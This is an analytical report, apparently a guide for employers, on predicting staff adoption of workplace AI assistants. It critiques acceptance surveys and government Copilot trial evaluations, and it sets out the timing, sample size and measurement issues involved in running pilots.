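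The weights also depend on the rollout. In UTAUT, social influence matters more where use is compulsory and less as people gain experience. Weights from a voluntary trial may be wrong for an office with a weekly usage target.

The equation for intention fits well. *Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology*, another Newcastle guide, reports that models before UTAUT explained about 40% of the variation in intention. *A Decision Framework for Selecting Technology Acceptance and Use Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 70% for UTAUT. Explaining 70% of the variation makes the typical error 45% smaller than it would be if everyone were predicted to have the average score (1 − √0.3).

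There are reasons to discount that figure. *A Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology* pooled 43 later studies and found that UTAUT performed worse in them than in the original paper. Some of the fit also comes from asking about usefulness and intention in the same survey, because someone who has just agreed that AI is useful will probably also agree that they intend to use it.

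### From intention to use

There is less evidence on actual use. *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?* (Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 79 studies and found that intention to use a technology was likely to correlate with actual use, while perceived usefulness and ease of use were less likely to. An employer that asks only whether staff think a tool is useful is therefore relying on a weaker predictor than their intention to use it.

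Even "use" in this literature usually means what people report. Szajna tested TAM against recorded use of an email system in *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* in 1996, but *A review on objective measurement of usage in technology acceptance studies* found that such measures were quite uncommon and that studies using them almost always ignored changes over time. It is therefore hard to estimate reliably how much of the variation in logged use these models explain. When Venkatesh and colleagues tested UTAUT on mobile internet users in 2012, it explained 56% of the variation in intention and 40% of the variation in use, but the users had reported that use themselves.

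Researchers still study intention to use technology more than actual use. In *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, Blut, Chong and colleagues (2022) drew on 1,935 samples with 737,112 users. Many of the studies had proposed new predictors of intention, but Blut and colleagues found only six that proposed new predictors of use. The team, which includes Venkatesh, one of the theory's creators, also argues that researchers have never properly replicated UTAUT.

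Psychologists have measured the intention–behaviour gap, the difference between what people say they will do and what they later do, more thoroughly in other fields. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies, many of them about health. Intention correlated with behaviour at 0.53, so it explained 28% of the variation in behaviour. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. If AI tools are similar, a launch campaign that greatly improves employees' survey answers will have about half as much effect on their use of the tools.

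Part of the gap between what employees say and what they do comes from asking a yes-or-no question. Suppose people answer yes whenever they think they are more likely than not to use a tool. If a hundred employees each have a 60% chance of using it, all of them will say yes and about 60 will use it, even if nobody lies or changes their mind. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 that yes-or-no answers can therefore give only a range for the share of people who will follow through. If 70% of staff say yes, and all staff judge their own chances correctly, anywhere from 35% (0.7 × 0.5) to 85% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) could end up using the tool. Asking for a percentage chance instead removes this problem, though people may still misjudge their chances.

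An employer that has kept its old survey answers can correct the new ones. Suppose that in February the insurer had asked its 400 claims handlers whether they would send letters drafted with the assistant every week:

| Answer in February | Handlers | Did so in May | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 257 | 141 | 55% |
| No or unsure | 143 | 29 | 20% |

If 210 of the 300 underwriters say yes, the forecast is 210 × 0.55 + 90 × 0.20, or about 134 people. That is 45% of the department, compared with the 70% who said yes. The correction assumes that underwriters follow through as often as claims handlers did, even though their job is different and they may not have a weekly target. It is still much better than using the uncorrected 70%. Some researchers now have language models answer acceptance surveys in employees' place, but simulated intentions would need the same correction.

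### Surveys of AI use at work

Recent studies of workplace AI have the same weakness. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) surveyed software developers at small and medium-sized Italian firms who already used generative AI about whether they intended to continue. In an earlier phase of the research, intentions matched reported and observed use reasonably well, but it is easier to predict whether people will continue a habit than whether they will start one. The questions about social influence worked so badly that they were left out of the final model.

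Wolfe and colleagues surveyed 2,257 employees of one multinational consultancy, of whom 1,256 (55.7%) said they used AI in their work. The survey added questions about attitude, confidence in one's own ability and anxiety to the UTAUT questions. Seniority was the only characteristic clearly related to adoption, which ranged from 50.0% among consultants to 70.4% among directors. Years of experience and region were not significantly related to it. Among employees who used AI, seniority, experience and region were almost unrelated to how often they used it.

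However, only the 1,256 users answered the UTAUT questions, so the study cannot show whether acceptance beliefs predict who adopts AI. According to the paper, non-users lack the experience to judge AI's usefulness. That may be true, but before a rollout, most of the people whose behaviour an employer wants to forecast are non-users.

Even among users, performance expectancy had a correlation of only 0.30 with intention, explaining 9% of the variation. Correcting for measurement error in the somewhat unreliable intention questions raises the correlation to about 0.42, or 18% of the variation. That is far below the full model's 70%, even considering that one belief should explain less and that current users probably differ little in their intention to continue.

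In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) looked instead at people's jobs and what they feared from AI. The totals and group sizes almost exactly match the 2025 paper's, so the two evidently use the same survey and should not count as independent evidence.

People whose jobs required a wider variety of skills were more likely to use AI. An increase of one unit in skill variety, apparently a standard deviation, was associated with 37% higher odds of adoption, enough to raise a 56% chance to about 63%. Autonomy was associated with 22% higher odds. Fear of losing skills or status did not significantly predict adoption, and people who felt that AI reduced their control over their work were slightly more likely to use it. Perhaps some used it because their managers expected them to.

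People who thought AI was adding to their tasks and responsibilities had been using it for longer. Reich and colleagues point out that either could cause the other, since heavy users see more of how AI affects a job. They call frequency and duration "depth of use", but neither measures how much of a person's work is done with the tool.

These predictors are very weak at forecasting what individuals will do. The table compares them with the figures above, using a forecast of the average for everyone as the baseline.

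| Prediction | Variation explained | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Intention, from UTAUT beliefs (original study) | 70% | 45% |
| Intention, from earlier models | 40% | 23% |
| Behaviour, from intention (Sheeran's meta-analysis) | 28% | 15% |
| How long people have used AI, from job and threat | 4.0% | 2% |
| How often people use AI, from job and threat | 2.9% | 1.5% |

An employer could still use skill variety to decide which departments to visit first, because small individual differences can add up across hundreds of people. It could not use these results to pick out the employees who will avoid the tool.

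### The Australian Treasury's Copilot trial

Few employers have recorded staff expectations of an AI tool and then followed up with the same people. The Australian Treasury did both for its *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025). For 14 weeks, from 20 May to 23 August 2024, 218 staff used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which put an AI assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. All of them had applied to take part. They attended an introductory session and had to pass a test, and 42 volunteered as "champions" to help their colleagues.

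The evaluators, who worked within the Treasury, surveyed participants at the start and again at the end. They could match the answers of 100 people:

| | At the start | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% of workload could be / was done more effectively | 6% | 59% |
| 25–50% of workload | 75% | 38% |
| 50–75% of workload | 15% | 2% |
| 75–100% of workload | 4% | 1% |
| Copilot will improve / has improved my speed | 85% | 49% |
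| Copilot will improve / has improved the quality of my work | 46% | 39% |
| Positive about using Copilot at Treasury | 83% | 58% |
| Negative about using Copilot at Treasury | 0% | 21% |

Using the midpoint of each band, the average share of workload fell from about 42% in the first survey to 24% in the second. These figures are hard to compare because the first survey asked how much work "automation" could help with, while the second asked how much Copilot had helped with. Someone could reasonably have believed that a machine could do half their job without expecting Copilot to do so in 14 weeks. The questions about speed and quality are better tests because they named Copilot both times. By those measures, staff were far too optimistic about speed and only a little too optimistic about quality.

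The first survey also opened on the day the trial began and stayed open for ten working days, so some participants may have tried Copilot before they recorded their expectations. If so, their original expectations could have been higher or lower than the table shows.

People were better at predicting whether they would use Copilot than how much. When they applied, 88% said they intended to use it for structured content such as project plans and first drafts, and 80% of those who answered the final survey had done so. But for each of the trial's four types of task, about half of respondents had used it less than once a week. Overall, 22% said they had used Copilot at least four or five times a week, 39% two or three times a week, 37% less than once a week and 2% never.

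The Australian Treasury gives several explanations for the shortfall. Participants struggled to write good prompts, and Copilot sometimes invented content or attributed statements to the wrong people. Checking and correcting its drafts could take longer than writing from scratch. Copilot could not work with PDFs or across several programs at once, probably because of the department's security settings. Staff also wanted more training and had trouble finding time to learn. A Microsoft representative had told the project team that learning to use the product well could take up to 12 weeks, nearly the length of the trial.

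Expectations were also high at the start. The recruitment material mentioned that Copilot ran on the same technology as ChatGPT, and 79% of respondents to the first survey had some experience with generative AI in their private lives. Many seem to have expected the chatbot they knew from home and been disappointed by a more restricted version at work.

The licences may still have been worth buying. The evaluators estimated that a mid-level employee would have to move only 13 minutes a week from low-value to higher-value work to cover the cost, and they thought the benefits probably exceeded it. Because a tool can pay for itself even if it disappoints staff, a forecast of how employees will respond is not enough to decide whether to buy it.

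The trial tested a 2024 product, and some of the complaints are about limits that current assistants may not have, so the 49% is not a reliable base rate for a rollout in 2027. The error may also go in the opposite direction, because employees who gave up on an assistant in 2024 might now expect too little of a much better one.

### Why a survey after the event is weak evidence

The Treasury surveyed its staff twice, but many employers survey staff only after a trial and use the answers to decide about the next rollout. This creates several problems.

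People first have to remember what they did. The final survey asked participants to sum up 14 weeks of use in a single answer, and the options went from "less than once a week" to "2-3 times a week", so someone who used Copilot every Friday had no accurate answer. Judging benefits from memory is even harder. METR's programmers thought AI tools had sped them up when the tools had actually slowed them down.

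A single survey also can't show whether use is rising or falling. The Treasury ran a short poll every fortnight, and the share of respondents who had used Copilot less than once a week or not at all rose from 24% in the second poll to 29%, 38% and then 40%. Response rates were low and different people may have answered each time, so these figures only hint at a decline. Forecasters still need such evidence, because a tool used by half the staff has different prospects if use is growing than if it is falling. In the government-wide trial that the Treasury joined, the Digital Transformation Agency repeated only three questions from its earlier surveys in the final one.

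Another problem is that a survey can overstate the link between beliefs and use when the same person reports both. Suppose the true correlation between finding a tool useful and using it is 0.2, and 30% of the variation in each answer comes from something else that affects both, such as a good mood or a wish to seem modern. The correlation in the survey will then be 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44, and usefulness will appear to explain 19% of the variation in use when it explains 4%. Measuring use from system logs removes this shared influence.

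The Treasury had no such logs in its evaluation, but it surveyed managers. Of the 49 who replied, 59% saw no effect on their team's efficiency and 80% saw none on timeliness. Managers may miss small savings on routine tasks, so the staff who felt faster may still have been right. But the managers' answers suggest that any time saved didn't change when work was finished.

The people who gave up on a tool are the least likely to fill in a survey about it. Trial coordinators at the Treasury noticed that participants with bad experiences stopped responding to messages about the trial. Of the 232 people the evaluators counted as participants, 136 answered the question about how often they used Copilot, and 3 of them (2%) said they had never used it. The true share of non-users could be anywhere from 1%, if the other 96 all used it, to 43%, if none of them did. It is probably much nearer 1%, but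 the survey alone cannot establish that. Across the whole government trial, 1,556 people answered the survey before use and 831 answered the one afterwards, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*.

Employers can reduce non-response bias with little effort. System logs cover people who ignore surveys, and phoning twenty randomly chosen non-respondents would reveal more than sending everyone another reminder.

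### Staff who agree and do not adopt

Some employees hide what they think when they answer a survey. Narayandas and Zhang's "symbolic adoption" is likely to appear in questionnaires as well as in meetings if people believe management can identify them. The Treasury's survey required a work email address so that the evaluators could match answers. The evaluators promised confidentiality and removed the addresses afterwards, but employees who feared seeming behind the times had to trust them to keep that promise.

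The economist Timur Kuran called this behaviour preference falsification in a 1995 book about public opinion. People hide an unpopular view, and their silence makes others who share it think they are alone. Apparent support in an office can therefore be widespread but fragile. If two respected underwriters admit that they never open the assistant, colleagues who had been pretending to support it may stop pretending, and use could fall quickly without any change in the tool.

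Employees might also under-report their use of AI if they worry about being seen to rely on it. The freelancers in Almog's study relied less on AI when an evaluator could see them using it. A forecaster therefore can't allow for politeness just by subtracting a few points from every survey.

A list experiment protects employees better than a promise of confidentiality. The employer randomly splits the 300 underwriters into two groups of 150. Each person in the first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I prefer to work in the morning", and reports how many are true of them, but not which ones. The second group does the same with a fifth statement added, "I plan to use the assistant as little as I can get away with". If the averages are 2.10 and 2.38, about 28% of the second group agreed with the sensitive statement. If only 10% admit to it when asked directly, the 18-point difference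 is an estimate of concealed resistance.

The protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is about 23 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 51%. The method suits an organisation with thousands of staff better than a single department. For the underwriters, the insurer would learn more by having an outside firm run an anonymous survey and comparing the totals with the logs.

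### Better questions

Someone who plans to open an AI tool once can truthfully agree with the statement "I intend to use AI in the next six months." A concrete scenario leaves less room for agreement without commitment. The insurer could ask, "On Monday you have eight renewal letters to write. Your manager can see how often you use the assistant. How many letters will you start with it?" The answer is a number that shows how much the employee expects to use the assistant, and the insurer can check it later.

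Scenarios can also test parts of the plan. If a random half of the staff read that managers can see the logs and the other half read that they cannot, the difference in their answers estimates how much visibility matters to them. If the first group says three letters and the second says four, the insurer has reason to reconsider who can see the logs. The exact size of the difference is less reliable, because people are still predicting their own behaviour.

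Asking employees detailed questions about what they will do may change what they do. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests of plans that specify when and where a person will act, and found a medium-to-large effect on follow-through. An underwriter who has just imagined writing Monday's letters with the assistant may be more likely to use it that day. An employer can check for this by surveying a random part of the department and later comparing its usage logs with those of the employees who weren't surveyed.

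When several rollouts are possible, staff can choose between them. Each person sees pairs of plans that differ at random in features such as training, targets and access to logs. The choices reveal how much weight each feature carries. Suppose training is worth +0.5, a weekly target −0.4 and logs that managers can see −0.9. A voluntary plan with training then scores 0.5, while a plan with all three features scores −0.8. Under the standard model for such data, the share who prefer the voluntary plan is

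*1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.5 − (−0.8))) = 79%*

This addresses the problem Vaid and Whillans raise, since the employer gets information about plans it will never carry out. But the 79% figure measures how many people prefer the plan, not how many will use the tool under it. People may prefer voluntary use because it lets them do without the assistant.

Short diaries rely less on memory and record how use changes over time. At the end of each working day, employees note how many letters they wrote, how many they started with the assistant, and why they wrote the others without it. The UK trade department included a diary study in its evaluation of Copilot. Two minutes a day is a small burden, but busy employees and those who have lost interest will skip entries, so researchers should treat missing entries with the same suspicion as survey non-response.

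A diary is also useful before the tool arrives. Suppose underwriters keep one for two weeks and find that only 6 of their 20 weekly letters are routine enough for the assistant. Depth of use could then reach about 30% at most, unless the work changes. If an underwriter says she will use the assistant for half her letters, the insurer can question that forecast before it buys a licence.

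## Running a pilot: time, sample size and measurement

A pilot lets an employer observe how staff use a tool instead of asking them to predict it. The insurer could give its drafting assistant to some of the underwriters, record how they use it and compare their work with that of underwriters who don't have it. But a good pilot takes months and may need more people than the department employs. Many pilots also have no usable comparison, so employers ask participants how much the tool helped instead.

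### From choosing staff to the final report

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises planning the evaluation before introducing the tool. Employers can deploy software very quickly, which leaves little time to record how people worked without it. For the underwriters, a pilot might go like this:

1. Choose staff (three weeks). The insurer lists every team that would eventually get the assistant and draws some of them at random, without asking for volunteers.
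2. Set up a comparison group (one week). Chance decides which of those teams get the assistant now and which carry on as before.
3. Measure before (four weeks). The insurer records how long letters take, how many contain errors and how engaged people feel, in both groups.
4. Run the pilot (twelve weeks). Staff get the training, rules and targets that they would get in the full rollout.
5. Measure after (three weeks). The insurer repeats the earlier measurements in both groups.
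6. Report (five weeks). Analysts compare the groups according to a plan they wrote before seeing any data, and name the version of the tool they tested.

This takes 28 weeks, and staff have the assistant for only 12 of them.

According to the guidance, an employer can randomise when people get access instead of who gets it, or give everyone access and randomise who receives encouragement, such as extra training. Randomising encouragement is useful when the tool is already on every computer, but it requires far more people. If encouragement raises use from 40% to 60%, it changes the behaviour of only 20 people in every hundred, so the difference in average output between the groups is a fifth of the tool's effect on those 20. Detecting that difference takes 25 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.2²) as a trial in which everyone in one group uses the tool and nobody in the other does.

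### Where the time goes

Four studies of Microsoft 365 Copilot show how long a pilot takes in practice. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 British government staff at 12 organisations. Two of those organisations published their own reports, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) and *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026). The fourth study is Microsoft's randomised experiment, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*.

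| Study | First licences | End of trial | Results published | Months from first licences to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 30 September 2024 | 31 December 2024 | June 2025 | About 9 |
| Department for Business and Trade | October 2024 | 30 December 2024 | August 2025 | About 10 |
| Department for Work and Pensions | October 2024 | March 2025 | 29 January 2026 | About 15 |
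| *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* | September 2023 | October 2024 | May 2025 | About 20 |

In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, staff had Copilot for up to three months. They kept diaries in November, but the evaluators did not start interviewing them until 13 February, six weeks after the pilot ended. The evaluators also watched some of them work in late February and early March. On 14 April the Department for Business and Trade (2025) wrote that it was still evaluating the tool. Thomas and Woolgar (2025) announced the results on the department's blog on 25 September, in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*.

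Managers wait less time for results than publication dates suggest, because they can see the results before the public does. They can also act without results. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free, more limited version of Copilot in April 2025, nine months before it published its evaluation of the paid version.

Meanwhile, Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-5 to Copilot in August 2025, the month of the Department for Business and Trade's report, and GPT-5.2 that December, before the Department for Work and Pensions had published anything. By METR's measure, the length of software task that leading models can complete has doubled about every 128 days since 2023. At that rate, that length would have grown about fourteenfold between October 2024 and the end of January 2026. Writing letters is different from software work, and people's habits change more slowly than models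 do, so old pilots still have some value. But their findings about what the tool can't do go out of date quickly.

An employer can save some of this time by taking the baseline from logs and existing work records, and by having analysts write their code while the pilot is running. Shortening the period in which staff use the tool is riskier, because both its effects and how much people use it change over time.

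### Effects that take time to appear

Learning a new tool takes time away from work. People try prompts that fail, check drafts they don't yet trust and argue about who should approve them. Output may therefore fall before it rises above its old level. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of its graph.

Suppose the assistant lowers an underwriter's output by 7% in the first week, and the effect then improves by one percentage point a week until output settles at 6% above its old level. Over a 12-week pilot, output would average 1.5% below its old level, and the insurer might cancel the project. Over the first full year, it would have averaged about 4% above that level. Reporting each week separately would show the improvement, but even the last two weeks of the pilot, which average a 3.5% gain, would understate the eventual gain.

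The best evidence of such a dip from AI comes from factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers' use of AI in 2017 and 2021. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity, after controlling for many features of each plant. For businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether a lack of AI skills held them back, they estimated that AI lowered productivity by about 44%, though they warn against applying that figure to digitally advanced firms.

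The plants that used AI had more unfinished goods in stock, bought more robots and shed workers, which suggests that they were reorganising production. At older plants, about half the loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well. Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. This growth is an average for surviving businesses, so it excludes any that the initial losses helped to close.

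McElheran and colleagues cannot say when the losses turned into gains, because they don't know what year each plant adopted AI. Their results therefore give employers a reason to distrust a short pilot, but don't show how long a pilot should be. A drafting assistant also needs no new machinery, so the dip may be much smaller and shorter than in a factory.

In Microsoft's experiment, workers spent less time on email in the first month after they got Copilot, and this continued for the rest of the study. Time in meetings did not fall, even though people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* suggests that workers can change how they handle their own inbox, but need their colleagues' agreement to change how they hold meetings. If so, a three-month pilot may be long enough to measure whether underwriters write letters faster, but far too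 short to measure what happens once the insurer reorganises the department around the assistant.

### Novelty

Use often falls after the first few weeks, because people try a new tool out of curiosity and then lose interest. In Microsoft's experiment, 55% of workers with a licence used Copilot in the first week, but weekly use had settled at around 37% by the final two months. Introductory training sessions at some firms probably also raised early use. An employer that forecast long-term use from the first week would have been about 18 percentage points too high. A short pilot can therefore overestimate long-term use, and it can also underestimate the effect on output if that effect grows over time.

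At the Department for Business and Trade, daily use peaked at 50% of licence holders on 8 October and averaged 30% on working days over the whole pilot. Some of that difference may be because the department gave licences to volunteers first, so the early figures may describe mainly its keenest staff. Weekly use hardly changed, averaging 64% and peaking at 68%.

Whether a pilot detects fading interest also depends on how it defines use. The Government Digital Service counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days as active, and by that definition adoption stayed at around 80% until the end of the trial. Someone who used it every day in October and once in December would count as active in both months. Interest may have faded somewhat, since Copilot use ended the trial ten points below its peak in Outlook and five points below in Word.

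### How many people a pilot needs

Suppose 40% of underwriters would use the assistant every week under plan A and 50% would under plan B. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80% power. It also wants no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if none exists, which is the significance level. If it assigns people to the plans individually, each group needs

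*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5] ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384 people*

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The expression in square brackets represents the random variation in the two groups. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting smaller differences takes much larger groups. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would require about 1,530 people in each group.

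Assigning individuals is often impractical. An underwriter with the assistant may share its drafts with the colleague at the next desk, and a manager can't easily set a usage target for half a team. The insurer would then assign whole teams, but members of a team resemble one another because they share a manager and similar work. Ten people from one team therefore provide less information than ten people from different teams. The required sample grows by the design effect:

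*design effect = 1 + (team size − 1) × r*

Here r measures how alike teammates are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than two employees picked at random and 1 if everyone in a team behaves identically. With teams of ten and an r of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and each group needs about 730 people, or 73 teams.

The value of r is hard to know beforehand. In Microsoft's experiment, a worker's firm explained 25.6% of the variation in how many weeks they used Copilot. Teams within one firm may differ less than firms do, but if r were 0.25, each group would need about 1,250 people. An employer can estimate r for its own teams from the logs of an earlier software launch.

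Suppose the insurer wants to compare three rollouts: voluntary use, a weekly target and paid training time. That requires three pairwise comparisons, and each one adds a chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. The Department for Work and Pensions used it in its evaluation, for which it had planned eleven tests.

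| How the insurer assigns plans | People per plan | Total for three plans |
|---|---|---|
| Individually | 384 | 1,152 |
| By team | 730 | 2,190 |
| By team, corrected for three comparisons | 975 | 2,925 |

If the insurer assigned its 300 underwriters by team, with 100 on each plan, it would have only about an 18% chance of detecting the 10-point difference between two of the plans, even without the correction. A difference would have to reach about 19 points to count as significant, so if the insurer did detect this one, its estimate would be almost twice the true difference. A pilot of this size could reliably detect only a much larger difference, such as about 40% versus 66%. The insurer would do better to compare two very different plans than three similar ones, and to report a range instead of declaring a winner.

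Measuring a baseline can reduce the number of people a pilot needs. If the time underwriters spend on letters before the pilot correlates at 0.6 with the time they spend during it, adjusting for the earlier figure removes 36% of the variation, so a pilot that assigns people individually needs 36% fewer people. A baseline helps less when the pilot measures use of a new tool, because nobody has used the tool before. In Microsoft's experiment, workers' earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained only 11.8% of the variation in Copilot use. Adjusting for them would lower the required sample from 384 to about 340.

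### The Department for Business and Trade's pilot

The Department for Business and Trade had plenty of Copilot licences for a useful experiment, but it designed its pilot mainly to learn about users' experiences. It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of UK-based staff, balanced by grade and part of the organisation. It took no measurements before the pilot and had no control group.

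The "control group" consisted of colleagues whom participants had named as doing similar work. Six of them gave their views, five in a focus group and one by email, and another five did test exercises. The licences allocated at random would have allowed a much better comparison with little extra effort. The department could have drawn a second random sample from people without licences, surveyed both groups and compared their answers.

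Most of the figures come from diaries in which licence holders recorded every task they used Copilot for during one week. The response rate was 32%, which left 300 usable diaries describing 1,424 tasks. Volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries. If there were 700 volunteers and 300 randomly chosen staff, about 35% of the volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with 18% of the others.

The evaluators noticed this imbalance but did not correct for it, because satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups. That test covered only people who had returned a diary, so it did not measure satisfaction among the hundreds who did not respond. It also included only about 54 of the randomly chosen staff, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

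The headline result was that 72% of respondents were satisfied with Copilot. Fewer than 1% were dissatisfied, and 19% did not answer the question. The satisfied respondents numbered 215, about a fifth of all licence holders. The others may have been just as satisfied, but the average licence holder used Copilot only 72 times in 63 working days, just over once a day.

To estimate time savings, the evaluators subtracted the time each task took from the person's guess at how long it would have taken without Copilot. They sensibly counted all the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot. For example, if someone spent half an hour generating an image and then discarded it, the evaluators recorded a loss of half an hour, regardless of how long the person thought it would have taken by hand.

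| Task | Hours saved, before correction | Hours saved, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The correction may undervalue new tasks, which can be worth doing. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, not how much faster they worked. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard quickly. If the researcher would never have built it by hand, the department's method would count the dashboard only as lost time.

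The evaluators also watched 11 people do fictional tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, compared with almost 42 minutes for the others, and did it more accurately. They also made slides faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. At data analysis they were both slower and less accurate, although the diaries had recorded a time saving. With two or three people in each group, differences in skill could explain any of these results. But the evaluators concluded that the sessions showed similar trends to the diaries and that bias had little effect on the reported savings. That conclusion is hard to accept because, by their own account, two of the four tasks contradicted the diaries.

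The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of its Copilot pilot found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues in the control group had noticed no improvement. But the department says that measuring productivity was not a key aim and that it collected little data on it, so the evaluation does not show that productivity stayed the same. A forecaster can learn from this pilot which tasks people liked using Copilot for, but very little about its effect on the department's output.

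### Twenty-six minutes a day

The Government Digital Service reported that Copilot saved users in the cross-government trial an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The Department for Business and Trade's licences were part of the same trial, so the two evaluations are not independent evidence.

The 26-minute figure is an average of participants' own estimates, not of timed work. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 people chose a range for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators gave each person the midpoint of the chosen range, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. The average may be too low because the top range was capped, or too high because of memory errors or enthusiasm.

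The bigger problem is that only 36% of participants responded. 2% of respondents said they had never used Copilot, while the usage data suggest that around 20% of licence holders had not used it in the past month. These measures differ slightly, but the gap suggests that the survey missed many people who rarely used the tool. In the extreme case that everyone who didn't respond saved no time, the average for all 20,000 participants would be about 9 minutes.

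The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this by surveying 2,535 staff without Copilot as well as 1,716 users. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day, but the estimate depends heavily on how it adjusted for differences between the groups. Without any adjustment, the estimate was 10 minutes. Adjusting for business area, grade, gender, age, type of job and health barely changed it, but adding interest in AI raised it to 19. The department argues that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks in the first place, which would hide some of the benefit. However, it asked about interest in AI after users had had Copilot for months. Using Copilot may have changed their interest, in which case adjusting for it could create bias instead of removing it.

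The 19 minutes is also an average across eight routine tasks, not a daily total, so it can't be compared with the cross-government trial's 26 minutes. The evaluators estimated a daily saving for each task, such as 25 minutes on email and 26 on searching for information. These savings add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe.

Microsoft's experiment avoided most of these problems. Each of the 66 firms recruited at least twice as many workers as it had Copilot licences to assign at random. The researchers used activity logs for 7,137 workers, starting at least four months before anyone had a licence and continuing for up to six months afterwards. The logs covered workers with and without licences in the same way and did not depend on anyone's memory.

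Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, or about 15 minutes per working day, whether or not they used Copilot. For an employer deciding whether to buy licences, this is the relevant figure, because it includes the people who ignore the tool. The researchers also estimated a saving of 3.6 hours for those whom a licence turned into regular users, meaning that they used Copilot in at least half the weeks. The calculation divides the average effect by the share of such people:

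*1.29 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours*

This attributes the whole saving to regular users. If occasional users saved some time too, 3.6 hours is too high.

The experiment has limits. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The firms volunteered and chose which workers to recruit, so although random assignment made the two groups comparable, they may not be typical of workers at other employers. Some workers in the comparison group got licences anyway, and five firms left the study early. Most importantly, the logs record where people spent time, not what they achieved. Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before and completed no more documents overall, so the study cannot show whether they used the saved hours productively.

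### The effect of being observed

People may work differently when they know someone is studying them. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at an American factory in the 1920s. But when the economists Steven Levitt and John List reanalysed the surviving data in 2011, they found little sign of the dramatic effect described in textbooks. It is still a plausible problem for AI pilots, because participants often know that their managers hope for good results.

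Staff at the Department for Business and Trade were supposed to add a disclaimer to work they had done with AI. Nobody mentioned this rule in the interviews, but some people added the disclaimer during observed tasks, when a researcher was watching their screen. They may have done so every day, or only because they were being watched. The sessions also required participants to think aloud, which could change how long a task took.

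A comparison group helps only if the employer observes it as closely as the group using the tool. If the insurer interviews underwriters with the assistant every week but doesn't interview the others, it will measure the combined effect of the assistant and the extra attention. Logs are less intrusive than interviews, although people who know about the logs may still use the tool just to be seen using it.

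Participants who want to keep the tool also have a reason to give favourable answers. The Department for Work and Pensions used the same survey to ask users how much time Copilot saved them and whether they wanted their licences extended, and 77% were "extremely interested" in an extension. The insurer could reduce this incentive by deciding who will keep the assistant, and telling participants, before it surveys them.

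### When employees refuse to work without AI

All these designs assume that some people will work without the tool. METR found that this assumption can easily fail when it tried to update its 2025 experiment, in which AI had slowed experienced programmers down. In a follow-up that started in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, who contributed more than 800 tasks from their own projects. As before, METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI.

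Among the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these results suggest a modest speed-up that might be zero. METR considers them unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

Developers had become unwilling to give up AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

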